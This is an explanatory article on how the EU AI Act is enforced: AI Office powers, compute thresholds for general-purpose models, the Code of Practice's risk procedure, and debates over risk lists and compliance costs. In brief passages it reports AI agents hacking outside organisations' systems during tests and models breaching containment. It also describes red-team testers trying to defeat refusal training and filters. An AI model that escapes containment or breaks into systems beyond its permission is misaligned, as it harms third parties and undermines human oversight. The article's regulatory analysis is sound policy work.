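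The AI Office's exclusive role covers the providers of these systems, but deployers only if they belong to the same corporate group. The Dutch authority would therefore still supervise the hospital, even if the AI Office supervised the software company. The company would report the death to the AI Office, which must pass the information to the authority in the provider's country, here Germany. The amendment does not require the Office to send it to the country where the patient died, so the Dutch authority would have to rely on the hospital's notification or on general cooperation between authorities.

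The Office can demand information, order access to a system, require a company to preserve data, and inspect its premises. A national authority that suspects a breach can ask the Office to act, and the Office must say within four months whether it will.

During an investigation, a company can offer commitments. A platform accused of using a biased system to rank job applicants might offer to remove the faulty feature, publish error rates for men and women, and pay for an outside audit every six months. If the Office is satisfied, it can make the commitments binding and close the case, and it must publish that decision. It can reopen the case if the facts change materially, if the company breaks its commitments, or if the company supplied incomplete or misleading information.

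The Office can enforce binding commitments by imposing periodic payments of up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day of delay. For a company with an annual turnover of €36.5 billion, that is up to €5 million a day.

Commitments can bring a remedy sooner than a long dispute over whether the company broke the law. But the case may close without a finding of infringement, so a rejected applicant who wants to sue would have to prove the breach, although the published decision may help. Commitments therefore seem best suited to harm that the company can still prevent, and less suited to cases where many people have already been harmed.

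In the December 2025 slides in the Council of the European Union document, the Commission estimated that the Office would need 53 full-time staff for its new role, 15 of them redeployed from other work. It estimated that the member states would together need 117 to do the same job.

### What if nobody reports the harm?

Most of the triggers depend on someone noticing a problem and connecting it to the AI system. The woman in Utrecht died in the hospital, where doctors reviewed her case. Another patient might go home after a long wait and die there two days later, and the hospital might never hear of it. Someone who survives with a damaged heart may blame the crowded waiting room rather than the AI system.

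Even when staff notice a mistake, the authority may not learn of it. If nurses notice half of the serious mistakes, trace half of those to the program, and the hospital reports half of the traced cases, the authority learns of one in eight. The hospital also has reasons to stay silent, since a report can lead to a lawsuit, bad publicity and the loss of a program that saves ten hours of work a day. The provider has a similar conflict of interest, because the reporting period starts only when someone becomes aware of the incident, and a provider that collects little data will learn of few incidents. Article 72 counters this by requiring providers to collect data actively, but it leaves much of the detail to them.

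Logs can reveal some unreported harm. They should show how the program ranked each patient and whether a nurse changed the ranking, but someone has to compare them with medical records to find out who later had a heart attack. Logs must be kept for at least six months, which may be too short for a rare error to form a pattern.

Anyone with grounds to think that a company has breached the Act can also complain to a market surveillance authority under Article 85. The authority must take complaints into account, but the Act doesn't entitle the person who complains to a particular measure. EU whistleblower law protects staff who report a breach, which may matter more here because a nurse sees hundreds of rankings, while a patient sees at most one.

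Inspections are the only one of these safeguards that works without a victim, a nurse or a company coming forward. An authority could take the triage logs of ten hospitals, match them with the final diagnoses and calculate the error rate for women. In 250 cases from one quarter, it would expect to find 20 wrong rankings instead of the 10 implied by the instructions, enough to justify an evaluation under Article 79. The authority would need statisticians, lawful access to health data and a reason to choose triage software over thousands of other products. The Act sets no minimum number of inspections, so the chance of finding such a fault will depend largely on how many inspectors each country pays for.

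## How do duties scale for general-purpose AI models?

The duties for high-risk systems depend on a system's intended purpose, but a general-purpose AI model has no single purpose. The language model inside a recruitment tool can also debug a program, write a sonnet or explain a chemical reaction, and the company that trained it can't know in advance which of these its customers will want.

The Act therefore grades these models by their capabilities and reach. The European Parliament's research service describes the Act as regulating systems according to their risks and models according to their capabilities. The Act still considers the risks of models through the term "systemic risk", which Article 3(65) defines as a risk specific to the most advanced capabilities, with a significant impact on the EU market. The impact can come from the model's reach, or from actual or foreseeable harm to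 public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The harm must also be able to spread at scale among the companies that build on the model and their customers.

Reach matters because a fault in a general-purpose model can affect every program that other companies have built on it, while a fault in a single CV-sorting program affects the employers that bought it. Each program still has its own risk category, so the provider of the CV-sorting program has the high-risk duties whatever the model's developer does.

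### Two levels of duties

The Commission published guidelines in July 2025 on which models count as general-purpose. According to Technology's Legal Edge (2025), the guidelines' criteria are at least 10²³ floating-point operations of training and an ability to generate content such as language. A floating-point operation is a single calculation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. The figure is only a guide, since a large model that just transcribes speech is not general-purpose.

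All providers of general-purpose models have the duties in Article 53. Article 55 adds more for models with systemic risk.

| Duty | General-purpose models | Models with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for the authorities | Yes, unless open-source | Yes |
| Give information to companies that build on the model | Yes, unless open-source | Yes |
| Have a policy for complying with EU copyright law | Yes | Yes |
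| Publish a summary of the training content | Yes | Yes |
| Evaluate the model, including by simulated attacks | No | Yes |
| Assess and mitigate systemic risks | No | Yes |
| Record and report serious incidents | No | Yes |
| Protect the model and its hardware against attack | No | Yes |

These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but providers of models that were on the market before then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Providers outside the EU must also appoint a representative in the EU, unless their model is open-source and has no systemic risk.

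The open-source exemption does not cover models with systemic risk. This is sensible, because a developer cannot take back a model's published weights (the numbers that training produces) if the model turns out to be dangerous.

### Counting the computation

Under Article 51, reproduced by activeMind.legal, a model reaches the higher level if it has "high impact capabilities" or if the European Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The law presumes high-impact capabilities when the total computation used in training exceeds 10²⁵ floating-point operations, a hundred times the amount at which a model counts as general-purpose. The Commission's question-and-answer document *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) describes the 10²⁵ threshold as an initial way to capture the most advanced models.

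Engineers estimate the computation for a language model with a rule of thumb:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are a model's adjustable numbers, and tokens are the words or parts of words it learns from. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four to work out how to improve that prediction.

Suppose a company in Stockholm trains a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens:

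6 × 10¹¹ × 1.5 × 10¹³ = 9 × 10²⁴

The model is 10% below the threshold. The company then uses another 1.5 × 10²⁴ operations to train it to solve harder problems step by step. The total rises to 1.05 × 10²⁵, and the presumption applies. The further training counts because recital 111 includes everything meant to improve the model before release, such as fine-tuning and generating artificial training data.

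A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. Training takes a lot of planning (recital 112, reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *Recital 112*), and providers allocate computing power in advance. The two weeks could therefore start when the Stockholm company approves the second round of training, long before the model is finished.

Companies that adapt another developer's model usually don't take on these duties. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company becomes the provider of a modified model if the modification takes more than a third of the computation used for the original. For the Stockholm model, that threshold is 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations, far more than most customers would use.

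### Contesting the presumption

With its notification, the provider can argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. The Stockholm company might show that its model falls well behind the leading ones in programming, science and planning. The company bears the burden of proof. If it does not sufficiently substantiate its arguments, the Commission rejects them and the model keeps its classification.

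A general-purpose model's risk category depends on its capabilities, so test results can change the category, whereas a recruitment program remains high-risk even if it performs well in tests.

The Commission can also put a model that falls below the threshold in the higher category, on its own initiative or after a warning from the Scientific Panel, a group of independent experts. It has to consider the criteria in Annex XIII. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13* lists these criteria, which include the number of parameters, the quality or size of the data set, the computation used in training, benchmark results and the number of users. The Act presumes a high impact on the market once a model is available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU, so a model with average capabilities and a very large customer base could also qualify. A provider can ask for a reassessment six months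 after the Commission's decision, but must give new reasons.

### Is computation a good proxy for risk?

An obvious objection to the threshold is that the amount of computation used to train a model doesn't measure how dangerous it is. A developer can make a model safer by removing texts on dangerous viruses from the training data, without reducing the number of operations by much. A model can also become more capable after training if its users let it work longer on each question, but that computation doesn't count toward the threshold.

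The threshold will also become less accurate over time. Suppose, for illustration, that better methods halve the computation needed to reach a given level of ability each year. A competitor could then match the Stockholm model next year with about 5.3 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below the 10²⁵ threshold, and would have no duty to notify anyone. Cheaper chips cause the opposite error, because they let more companies train ordinary models above the threshold.

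Recital 111, on Mishcon de Reya's site, calls for the threshold to be adjusted as algorithms and hardware improve, and supplemented with capability benchmarks. Article 51 lets the Commission make these changes without a new law.

One argument for the threshold is that training computation can be estimated before a model exists. A capability test needs a model to test, and its result depends on how skilfully the tester prompts it. Exceeding the threshold also creates only a presumption of systemic risk, which the provider can rebut, and the Commission can designate models below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

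This defence is convincing for large models, because the provider of a harmless model above the threshold only has to do some paperwork and argue its case to the Commission. It is weaker for dangerous small models, because nobody has to report them and the Commission has to find them itself.

### From risk assessment to release

Article 55 requires providers to "assess and mitigate" systemic risks but does not give a procedure for doing so. The Safety and Security chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, sets one out. Independent experts wrote the chapter with help from companies, researchers and civil society groups. The Code's other two chapters, on transparency and copyright, cover the duties of all providers of general-purpose models.

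A provider that signs the chapter first writes a framework explaining how it will manage systemic risk. It then takes each model through five steps:

1. **Identify the risks.** Four are compulsory: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. The provider must also look for others.
2. **Analyse them.** It tests the model, works out how harm could come about, and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. Normally, independent outside evaluators must take part.
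3. **Compare the results with acceptance criteria.** The provider has defined these in its framework, usually as levels of capability, and must allow a safety margin for what its tests may have missed.
4. **Go ahead, mitigate or hold back.** If a risk is not acceptable, the provider adds safeguards and repeats the earlier steps. Until the risk is acceptable, it must restrict the model, keep it off the market or withdraw it, as necessary.
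5. **Report to the AI Office.** A model report sets out the results and the reasons for going ahead. It is normally due before release, but the AI Office does not have to approve it.

A Commission statement quoted by Fortune (2026) also lists threats to fundamental rights among the systemic risks. Under the Code, providers consider these threats when they look for risks beyond the four compulsory ones. A provider that finds no systemic risk to fundamental rights can therefore leave them out of the later steps, but it must always include cyberattacks, which are one of the four.

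Suppose, again with invented figures, that the Stockholm company decides before testing not to release a model that can break into more than 5 of 50 simulated company networks. To allow for weak testing, it sets a warning threshold of 3. The model breaks into 18. The company trains it to refuse such requests, adds a filter that blocks them, and asks outside testers to get around both. The testers break into 2 of the 50 networks, and the company releases the model through its own website.

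The company could not use the same result to justify publishing the weights, because anyone who downloaded the model could remove the filter and probably train away the refusals, which would bring the figure back towards 18. It would have to assess an open-weight release separately.

In this procedure, the result of the review determines what the company must do next. It may release a model that scores 2, but must add safeguards or delay the release if the model scores 18. The bank in Porto that assessed its credit scoring under Article 27 had no comparable obligation, since it could record a risk and carry on. The commitment also covers development, so a bad result may require a company to stop training a model as well as postpone its sale.

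But the company chose the limit of 5 itself. Providers of high-risk systems have much the same freedom when they judge residual risk. A provider following the Code has to justify its criteria, and the AI Office can challenge them. A rival could set its limit at 15 networks and still follow the procedure, at least until someone challenged that limit.

After release, signatories keep monitoring the model and report serious incidents. The reporting deadlines largely match those for high-risk systems, with an added five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches involving the model, such as theft of its weights.

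### Who inside the company is responsible?

A limit of 5 networks is of little use if nobody has the authority to stop a release when the model breaks into 18. Commitment 8 of the Code therefore covers who at a provider is responsible for systemic risk. *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a study the European Commission published on 28 October 2026, interprets the commitment's three measures.

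Measure 8.1 requires a provider to define and allocate four responsibilities. In the Stockholm company they might look like this:

| Responsibility | Who might have it | What that person or group does |
|---|---|---|
| Risk oversight | A committee of the board | Supervises how the company manages systemic risk |
| Risk ownership | The head of research | Manages the risks of the models the department develops |
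| Risk support and monitoring | The chief risk officer | Helps the risk owners and checks on them |
| Risk assurance | The head of internal audit | Tells the board whether the arrangements work |

The separation is meant to ensure that the people who want to release a model are not the only ones who judge it. If the head of research in this example also monitored the risks, the company would formally have filled all four roles but lost most of the benefit of separating them.

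Measure 8.2 requires providers to give these people suitable staff, money, information and computing power. Computing power is easy to overlook, but a safety team can't test the model properly without it. Measure 8.3 calls for providers to promote a healthy risk culture, which will be the hardest of the three measures to verify.

The study focuses on Measure 8.1 because its author thought it most needed clarification. It examines each measure's wording, legal context and purpose, and compares the measures with good practice in other safety-critical industries. From this it derives priorities for providers and a detailed checklist for Measure 8.1. The study is legal interpretation and advice and does not measure whether AI companies with clearer responsibilities have fewer incidents, so its case for the arrangement rests largely on the experience of other industries.

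### Who signed, and what signing is worth

The Commission's first list of signatories, published in August 2025, included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta had announced in July that it would not sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act.

Providers can choose whether to sign the Code, but they must comply with Article 55 either way. A provider that does not sign must show the Commission that it complies by other adequate means, so it has to devise and defend its own method. The Commission must take commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine.

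Signing the Code does not give a company the legal protection of a harmonised standard. The European Parliament's researchers point out that only harmonised standards give a presumption of conformity, although the Commission presents the Code as a comparable tool. No such standard is expected soon for general-purpose models, because the Commission had not requested one by October 2026. A signatory that follows every step of the Code could in theory still breach Article 55, although the Commission would find it awkward to punish a company for following a code it had endorsed.

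### The first requests for information

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers. Mätzler describes the earlier supervision as very cooperative and reads the requests as a sign that the grace period is over.

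*AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reports that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received information requests from the EU. The questions concerned cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Providers of models with systemic risk had to answer additional questions about Article 55.

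During tests in the summer of 2026, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic hacked into the systems of outside organisations. Officials quoted by Euronext said that both companies had briefed the Commission before the incidents became public. The companies also handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office considered them insufficient, according to a Euronews report cited in Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). *KI-Angriffe* (dpa-AFX, 2026) reported that the Commission had demanded information from both companies by 9 October.

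In November the news service Rapporteur reported that the Commission had asked the two companies for additional information. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, summarises the article. The Commission's own account, in the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, is similar, and adds that the Scientific Panel contributed questions. Together, the two accounts give four subjects:

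- every instance in which a model breached containment
- whether and where this affected the EU
- what the companies have since changed in their risk assessment, safety and security
- reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor

The first question covers much more than the incidents in the news, so a company that has had ten smaller escapes must now disclose them or risk a fine for an incomplete answer. The third question follows the logic of the Code, under which a serious incident should lead a provider to revisit its earlier assessment.

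### Does the Act cover a model that is still being tested?

The companies may have a defence. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* explains that the Act's exemption for research and testing before market release covers models as well as systems, and that its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for such work. Lawyers cited by Constantin argue that the Act therefore does not cover testing. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) treats the question as open.

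The exemption covers only activity "prior to" market release, so it does not apply if a company was testing a model it already sold in the EU. The defence is stronger for an unreleased model. The exemption excludes testing in real-world conditions, but the Act defines that as testing meant to gather data outside the laboratory, which hardly describes an accidental escape.

The Commission has another argument about unreleased models. A provider with any systemic-risk model on the market has to manage that model's risks, and an escape by an unreleased successor may be evidence that the company's containment is poor in general. This would justify questions about the company's security practices, but not necessarily a fine for the escape itself.

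If the lawyers are right, the Act has a serious gap. A model can do damage from inside a laboratory, and loss of control, one of the risks the Code lists, can happen before a product launch.

### What the Commission can do next

In late November, Uuk described the Commission as still gathering information. If the answers do not satisfy the Commission, Article 92 allows it to evaluate the models itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It set out the details in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, adopted on 20 July 2026.

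When evaluating a model, the Commission can ask for its source code, its weights, the infrastructure that hosts it, and every level of access that the provider's own employees have. It can also require the provider to switch off logging of the evaluators' activity. Otherwise, the provider could see the evaluators' questions and prepare its model for the next round.

Under Article 93, the Commission can then request that the provider take measures to comply with the Act, or add safeguards if an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk. It can also request that the provider restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The provider can offer commitments instead, which the Commission may make binding.

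In urgent cases, where there is a risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests that the Act protects, the Commission can order interim measures without waiting for an evaluation. These include keeping a model off the market. It needs only a prima facie finding of an infringement, meaning that the evidence points to one at first sight. For an AI company this is probably a greater threat than a fine, since it can lose its lead over competitors in a few months' delay.

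Before fining a provider, the Commission sends it preliminary findings and gives it at least 21 days to reply in writing. Article 101 caps the fine at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, the same limit that applies to most companies that breach high-risk duties. This cap also applies to a provider that refuses access to a model, ignores a request for information or gives a misleading answer.

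### Relying on the providers' word

Three AI policy organisations, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, wrote to EU leaders in autumn 2026 with the support of two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell. As Uuk reports, they object that the most demanding duties depend on providers' own declarations. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computation and test results, and to use all its powers if the information requests reveal problems.

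The Stockholm company shows how far this dependence goes. Its total of 1.05 × 10²⁵ operations is only 5% above the threshold. If it left out a tenth of its training, perhaps by forgetting the computation used to generate synthetic data, it would report nothing and have none of the Article 55 duties. Nobody outside the company sees how much electricity it uses. Even after it notifies, it chooses its own acceptance criteria, runs or commissions the tests and writes the report.

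As a check, the AI Office has opened channels for whistleblowers, complainants and companies that build on the models, according to Mätzler. The Scientific Panel can also issue an alert by simple majority, and with the support of a third of its members it can propose that the Commission request information from a provider. The AI Office may refuse such a proposal, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*.

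These checks help most when someone already suspects a problem. To find an unreported problem, the AI Office needs people who can test a frontier model at least as well as its developer. In June 2026 it had 140 staff, 40 of whom worked on AI safety, Pisonero Hernández reported for Agence Europe. They have to cover more than 30 companies, several of which release new models every few months.

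## Do the duties match the real risks, and what do they cost?

Under recital 26 of the AI Act, the rules for AI systems should match the intensity and scope of the risks those systems pose. Critics doubt that they do, and companies complain about the cost of complying. There is little evidence on either point, because no provider has yet had to meet the duties for high-risk systems.

### The case against fixed lists

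Martin Ebers, a legal scholar, argues in a study that key provisions of the Act are not truly risk-based. CCIA, an association of technology companies, publicised the study in a statement warning other lawmakers not to copy the Act uncritically.

Ebers objects to the closed list of high-risk uses. The legislators judged typical cases in advance, so the heavy duties attach to a system before anyone has assessed how dangerous that particular system is. The list therefore covers some harmless software, such as a tool that only finds duplicate applications. Because the tool works in a listed area, its provider has to claim and document the exemption for minor tasks. The list also leaves out some harmful software. A program that plans daily care in a nursing home, for example, may be neither a medical device nor a listed use, yet a bad plan could injure a resident.

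Ebers adds that the legislators had little evidence for their choices. The European Commission conceded in its 2021 impact assessment that robust evidence of harm from AI was scarce. Its staff screened 132 uses from a draft international technical report against ten criteria, similar to those the Commission must now use to change the list. Ebers calls the resulting categories largely arbitrary. That description seems too harsh for the Commission's first list, but fairer for the uses that Parliament and the Council added later with little or no explanation.

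Another complaint is that predictable software, which applies rules written by experts, can have the same high-risk duties as a neural network whose behaviour nobody can fully foresee. Ebers accepts that authorities can lessen this problem without a new law. Article 14 requires human oversight in proportion to a system's risks and autonomy, and Article 15 requires only an "appropriate" level of accuracy, so guidelines and standards can set lighter requirements for simpler systems.

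### Grading each situation instead

Novelli, Casolari and colleagues (2024), in *AI Risk Assessment*, propose to grade a system by the situation in which someone uses it. They adapt a method that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change uses for climate risks. An assessor examines four things, which they illustrate with software that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend:

- hazard, meaning what can go wrong with the system, such as outdated training data or a model nobody can inspect
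- exposure, meaning the people and values at stake, such as defendants and their right to a defence
- vulnerability, meaning whatever makes people more susceptible to the harm, such as poverty, or judges who cannot interpret the data
- response, meaning existing safeguards, such as a rule against using postcodes that reveal ethnic background

The assessor also considers how these factors combine. If the training data are biased but the model is transparent, a defence lawyer may spot the problem. In an opaque model the same bias can go unnoticed. The assessor then estimates how likely and how severe the harm is, and reads the category from a matrix:

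| Severity | 0–20% likely | 20–40% | 40–60% | 60–80% | 80–100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major | Limited | High | Unacceptable | Unacceptable | Unacceptable |
| Serious | Minimal | High | High | Unacceptable | Unacceptable |
| Moderate | Minimal | Limited | High | High | High |
| Light | Minimal | Minimal | Limited | High | High |
| Negligible | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Limited | Limited |

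Suppose an assessor treats a wrongful rejection by the CV-sorting program as a moderate harm. If the firm in Lyon has a recruiter read every application, a qualified applicant might have a 10% chance of being wrongly rejected, and the program would pose minimal risk. If another employer rejects the bottom half of applications without reading them and the chance is 45%, the same program would be high-risk there.

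In a second step, the assessor checks whether the category is proportionate, using a formula from the legal theorist Robert Alexy:

weight = (I × Wx) ÷ (C × Wy)

I is how far the category's rules interfere with the value the system serves, and C is how important it is to protect the competing value. Wx and Wy are the general weights of the two values. Novelli and colleagues suggest scores such as 1, 2, 4 and 16, and treat a result between 1 and 4 as proportionate. For a ban on the reoffending software, they score the interference with public safety at 16 and give safety a weight of 4. The competing principle, that criminal punishment requires personal guilt, gets 4 for both importance and weight:

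(16 × 4) ÷ (4 × 4) = 4

The ban narrowly passes. If the assessor had scored the importance of the competing principle at 2, the result would be 8 and the ban would be too strict.

The matrix has a similar weakness, because it does not specify the period or number of people to which a likelihood applies. A hospital triage tool might handle 100,000 patients a year and cause an average of one death per 100,000 patients. An assessor could justify rating it "limited", because the likelihood of death for a single patient is close to zero, or "unacceptable", because the chance of at least one death over a year is about 63%.

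### Why the legislators kept a list

In 2021, the Commission considered a related option in which the law would set only general criteria and each provider would assess its own system's risk. The Commission expected this to catch dangerous uses that its own list might miss. It rejected the option because companies would have faced more legal uncertainty and higher costs to find out whether the rules applied to them.

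A list also leaves providers less room to understate their risks. A provider that grades its own software has an incentive to score a competing value at 2 instead of 4, and outsiders would struggle to prove it wrong. With a list, any dispute is about what the software does, which an inspector can check more easily.

Novelli and colleagues acknowledge some of this, writing that broad categories make systems easier to approve and monitor and that scenario grading could deter investment at first. To limit arbitrary results, they propose that the Commission specify the main risk factors for each listed area and that national authorities assess particular cases. They consider their method more practical for a company's internal risk management than for reclassifying systems across the whole market. That use fits the Act well, since Article 9 already requires providers of high-risk systems to examine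 particular risks but doesn't prescribe a method.

Some critics doubt that anyone should grade risks to rights. Fry argues that every calculation of risk contains a judgment about whose interests matter most, and that marginalised groups tend to lose out. Ebers argues that conduct either violates a fundamental right or does not, so a scale from trivial to serious suits rights poorly. This is hard to reconcile with Ebers's call for case-by-case assessment, because an assessor who cannot rank violations cannot use them to grade individual systems.

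Respondents to the public consultation before the 2021 proposal were also divided: 42.5% wanted to limit new requirements to high-risk uses, while 30.6% doubted that limit. Among small and medium-sized enterprises, 51% were in favour and 21% against. More civil society organisations opposed the limit than supported it, and several organisations warned of loopholes for supposedly low-risk systems.

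### How many systems are high-risk?

The European Commission's *Executive Summary of the Impact Assessment Report* (2021) estimated that 5% to 15% of AI applications would be high-risk. This estimate was based on a first draft of the law.

The German organisation appliedAI tested it two years later in *Risk Classification of AI Systems from a Practical Perspective* (2023). Its researchers compared 106 examples of AI systems from a public library against the drafts of the Act then under negotiation. The examples covered ten company functions, such as purchasing and marketing.

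| Result | Systems | Share |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk | 19 | 18% |
| Low-risk | 44 | 42% |
| Unclear | 42 | 40% |
| Possibly prohibited | 1 | 1% |

The high-risk share could have been between 18% and 58%, depending on how the unclear cases turned out. Nine of the ten systems for human resources were high-risk, and 13 of the 14 for marketing and sales were low-risk.

These figures are also an early forecast. The examples illustrate what companies could do with AI and are not a sample of what they use, so a widely used recruitment program counts the same as a rarely used one. appliedAI Institute for Europe's *Risk Classification Database* notes that the analysis also left out the exemption for minor tasks. Still, the 40% is a problem for the argument that lists provide certainty. The researchers could not tell, for example, what counted as allocating a "task" to a worker, or whether a system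 was a safety component if a backup would prevent harm when it failed.

*Risky Business or Safe Bets*, a 2026 study by the appliedAI Institute for Europe, provides a newer and larger count, covering 628 German AI start-ups. The researchers collected 2,451 uses of AI from the companies' websites and product materials, sorted them by risk with the help of a language model, and had legal experts review the results. They gave each start-up the category of its riskiest use. Of the 559 start-ups they could classify, 25.4% were high-risk, 26.3% had only transparency duties, 48.3% were low-risk, and none offered a prohibited system.

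The institute concludes that the Commission's 5% to 15% does not hold for German start-ups. Its data do not quite show that, because the Commission counted applications and the institute counted companies. The start-ups had about four uses each. If every use had a 7% chance of being high-risk, independently of the others, the share of companies with at least one high-risk use would be:

1 − 0.93⁴ = 25%

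A quarter of companies could therefore have high-risk systems while the share of uses that are high-risk is well inside the Commission's range. The true share is probably higher than 7%, because a start-up with one recruitment tool is likely to have several. The researchers also relied on marketing descriptions and ignored the exemption for minor tasks, which would take some systems out of the high-risk category. The exemption does not cover profiling, but this limit may matter less in some places than others. EDPS (2025), by the EU institutions' data protection supervisor, recorded little profiling among the institutions' potentially high-risk systems.

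The study also gives an example that supports the list. Software that uses expected customer numbers to plan shifts may be low-risk, but it can easily become high-risk if it uses the characteristics of individual employees. The list treats these two programs differently even though they do the same job in the same company, so it is less crude than a list of sectors.

### Where the cost figures come from

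Most cost figures now in circulation go back to 2021. Renda, Arroyo and colleagues (2021) estimated compliance costs in *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, which they wrote for the Commission. The Commission then published lower figures, and the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, used the official material to produce higher ones. All these figures are early forecasts for a draft of the Act.

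| Source | What the estimate covers | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission | Meeting the requirements, per application | €6,000–7,000 once, plus €5,000–8,000 in recurring costs |
| European Commission | Verifying compliance, per application | €3,000–7,500 |
| Renda and colleagues | First year for a company with 50 employees and one product | €216,000–319,000 |
| Center for Data Innovation | A small company with one product that needs a quality management assessment | Up to €400,000 |

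The Commission's figures add up to between €14,000 and €22,500 in the first year, assuming the recurring costs arise once that year. The appliedAI Institute for Europe quotes a figure from the supporting study for the company with 50 employees that is about 14 times as high.

The cost of quality management probably explains most of the gap. ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021) says that Ben Mueller, who wrote the think tank's report, included the cost of setting up a quality management system, which runs to hundreds of thousands of euros. Commission staff replied that including it would be misleading, because most companies that make AI already have such a system. Tech Monitor quotes an EU official who called the €400,000 figure false and accused the think tank of confusing the impact assessment with the supporting study.

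The Commission's assumption is plausible for a maker of medical devices, which needs quality management anyway, but much less plausible for a start-up whose first product is a recruitment tool. The cost per system also depends on how many systems a company has. If quality management costs €200,000 to set up and everything else costs €20,000 per system, a company with one system pays €220,000 for it, while a company with ten pays €40,000 for each. The 2026 amendment's simplified quality management rules for smaller firms therefore address the right cost, though nobody yet knows how much they will save.

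SQ Magazine's *EU AI Act Compliance Cost Statistics* gives a more precise figure of €29,277 a year for one AI model. This figure also seems to come from the 2021 study. DataGuidance reports that the study put compliance at 17% of investment in AI, and €29,277 is 17% of about €172,000. The Commission's €7,000 is about 4% of the same sum, which matches the Commission's estimate that compliance would take up to 4–5% of investment in high-risk AI. Such a figure is what consultants expected five years ago for a typical system, and it doesn't measure what anyone has paid.

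Forecasts of the cost to the whole economy differ even more. The Commission expected a total of €100 million to €500 million by 2025. The Center for Data Innovation expected €10.9 billion a year by 2025 and €31 billion over five years. CEPS (2021), the research centre that led the supporting study, pointed out that the €31 billion figure led to headlines about a $36 billion law.

Mueller said the debate depended on what fraction of AI systems would be high-risk. The think tank argued that the Act would designate more than a third of the non-financial economy as high-risk. But the Act lists specific uses as high-risk, not whole sectors, and the Commission had already said that a document management program is low-risk even in a court. If the think tank's cost estimate treats all AI in those sectors as high-risk, it is far too high. The Commission's estimate may be too low, since it leaves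 out the quality management systems that start-ups have to build.

The Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which checks the Commission's impact assessments, gave an early version of the AI Act's assessment a negative opinion before approving a revised one. The UK government's *Evidence to support the analysis of impacts for artificial intelligence governance* adds that the supporting study calculated only compliance costs. It left out costs that companies pass on to consumers, any special burden on small firms, and any gain in consumer trust. Even an accurate cost figure cannot show whether the duties are proportionate without an estimate of the harm they prevent.

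Investors had not obviously reacted to the Act by July 2024, when the appliedAI Institute for Europe collected its data on start-up funding. High-risk start-ups had raised €7.2 million on average, compared with €5.7 million for low-risk ones. A few large investments distort both averages, and the data predate the Act's entry into force, so they are weak evidence of how investors will behave when the duties begin.

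### Equal risk, unequal duty

Even a perfect list would not guarantee equal duties for equal risks, because the Act also distinguishes by date and by type of product.

Article 111(2) exempts high-risk systems that reach the market before the duties for them take effect, until their design changes significantly. Suppose two companies sell equally biased programs for sorting CVs, one launched in November 2027 and the other in January 2028. Only the second program needs risk management, technical documentation and a conformity assessment. The first company can apparently keep selling copies of its program for years without them.

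Recital 177 justifies the exemption by the need for legal certainty, time to adapt and continuity for users. These are good reasons not to make a hospital switch off a working program overnight, but weaker reasons for an exemption with no end date. The exemption does end on 2 August 2030 for systems intended for public authorities, so a city council's CV program must comply by then, but a private employer's may never have to.

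The exemption can also discourage companies from improving their programs. The recital equates a significant change with a "substantial modification", which requires a new conformity assessment. If the first company retrains its program to treat women more fairly, it may lose the exemption, whereas leaving the bias in place adds no duties under the Act. The company may still have other reasons to fix the bias, because discrimination law applies to the employer and customers may demand a better product.

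Differences between products are easier to defend. Ebers complained that makers of intelligent machines would face two sets of similar but inconsistent rules. For example, the Machinery Regulation requires a machine to be able to record data on safety-related decisions, while the AI Act requires a system to log events automatically throughout its life. The 2026 amendment removed most of this overlap by leaving machinery to its own law.

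The duties for AI in machinery will depend on the requirements that the Commission writes into the Machinery Regulation. For example, the same camera software could detect people in the way of a lift door or an industrial robot, but the lift remains under the AI Act while the robot comes under the Machinery Regulation. According to the amendment's preamble, laws such as the Machinery Regulation will contain requirements that correspond to Articles 8 to 15 of the AI Act, which cover the system itself, including risk management and human oversight. Those articles do not include the deployer's duties in Article 26, so a factory using the robot may have fewer duties under AI law than the owner of an office building with the lift, though workplace safety law might fill the gap.

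For most other products, Article 2(13) lets the Commission limit particular duties where product law already protects people equally well. It must specify the products, duties and conditions, and must not lower the level of protection. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act shows how this can work. A high-risk system that meets that law's essential requirements also counts as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements, as far as the manufacturer's declaration of conformity covers them, so the company doesn't have to do the same work twice.

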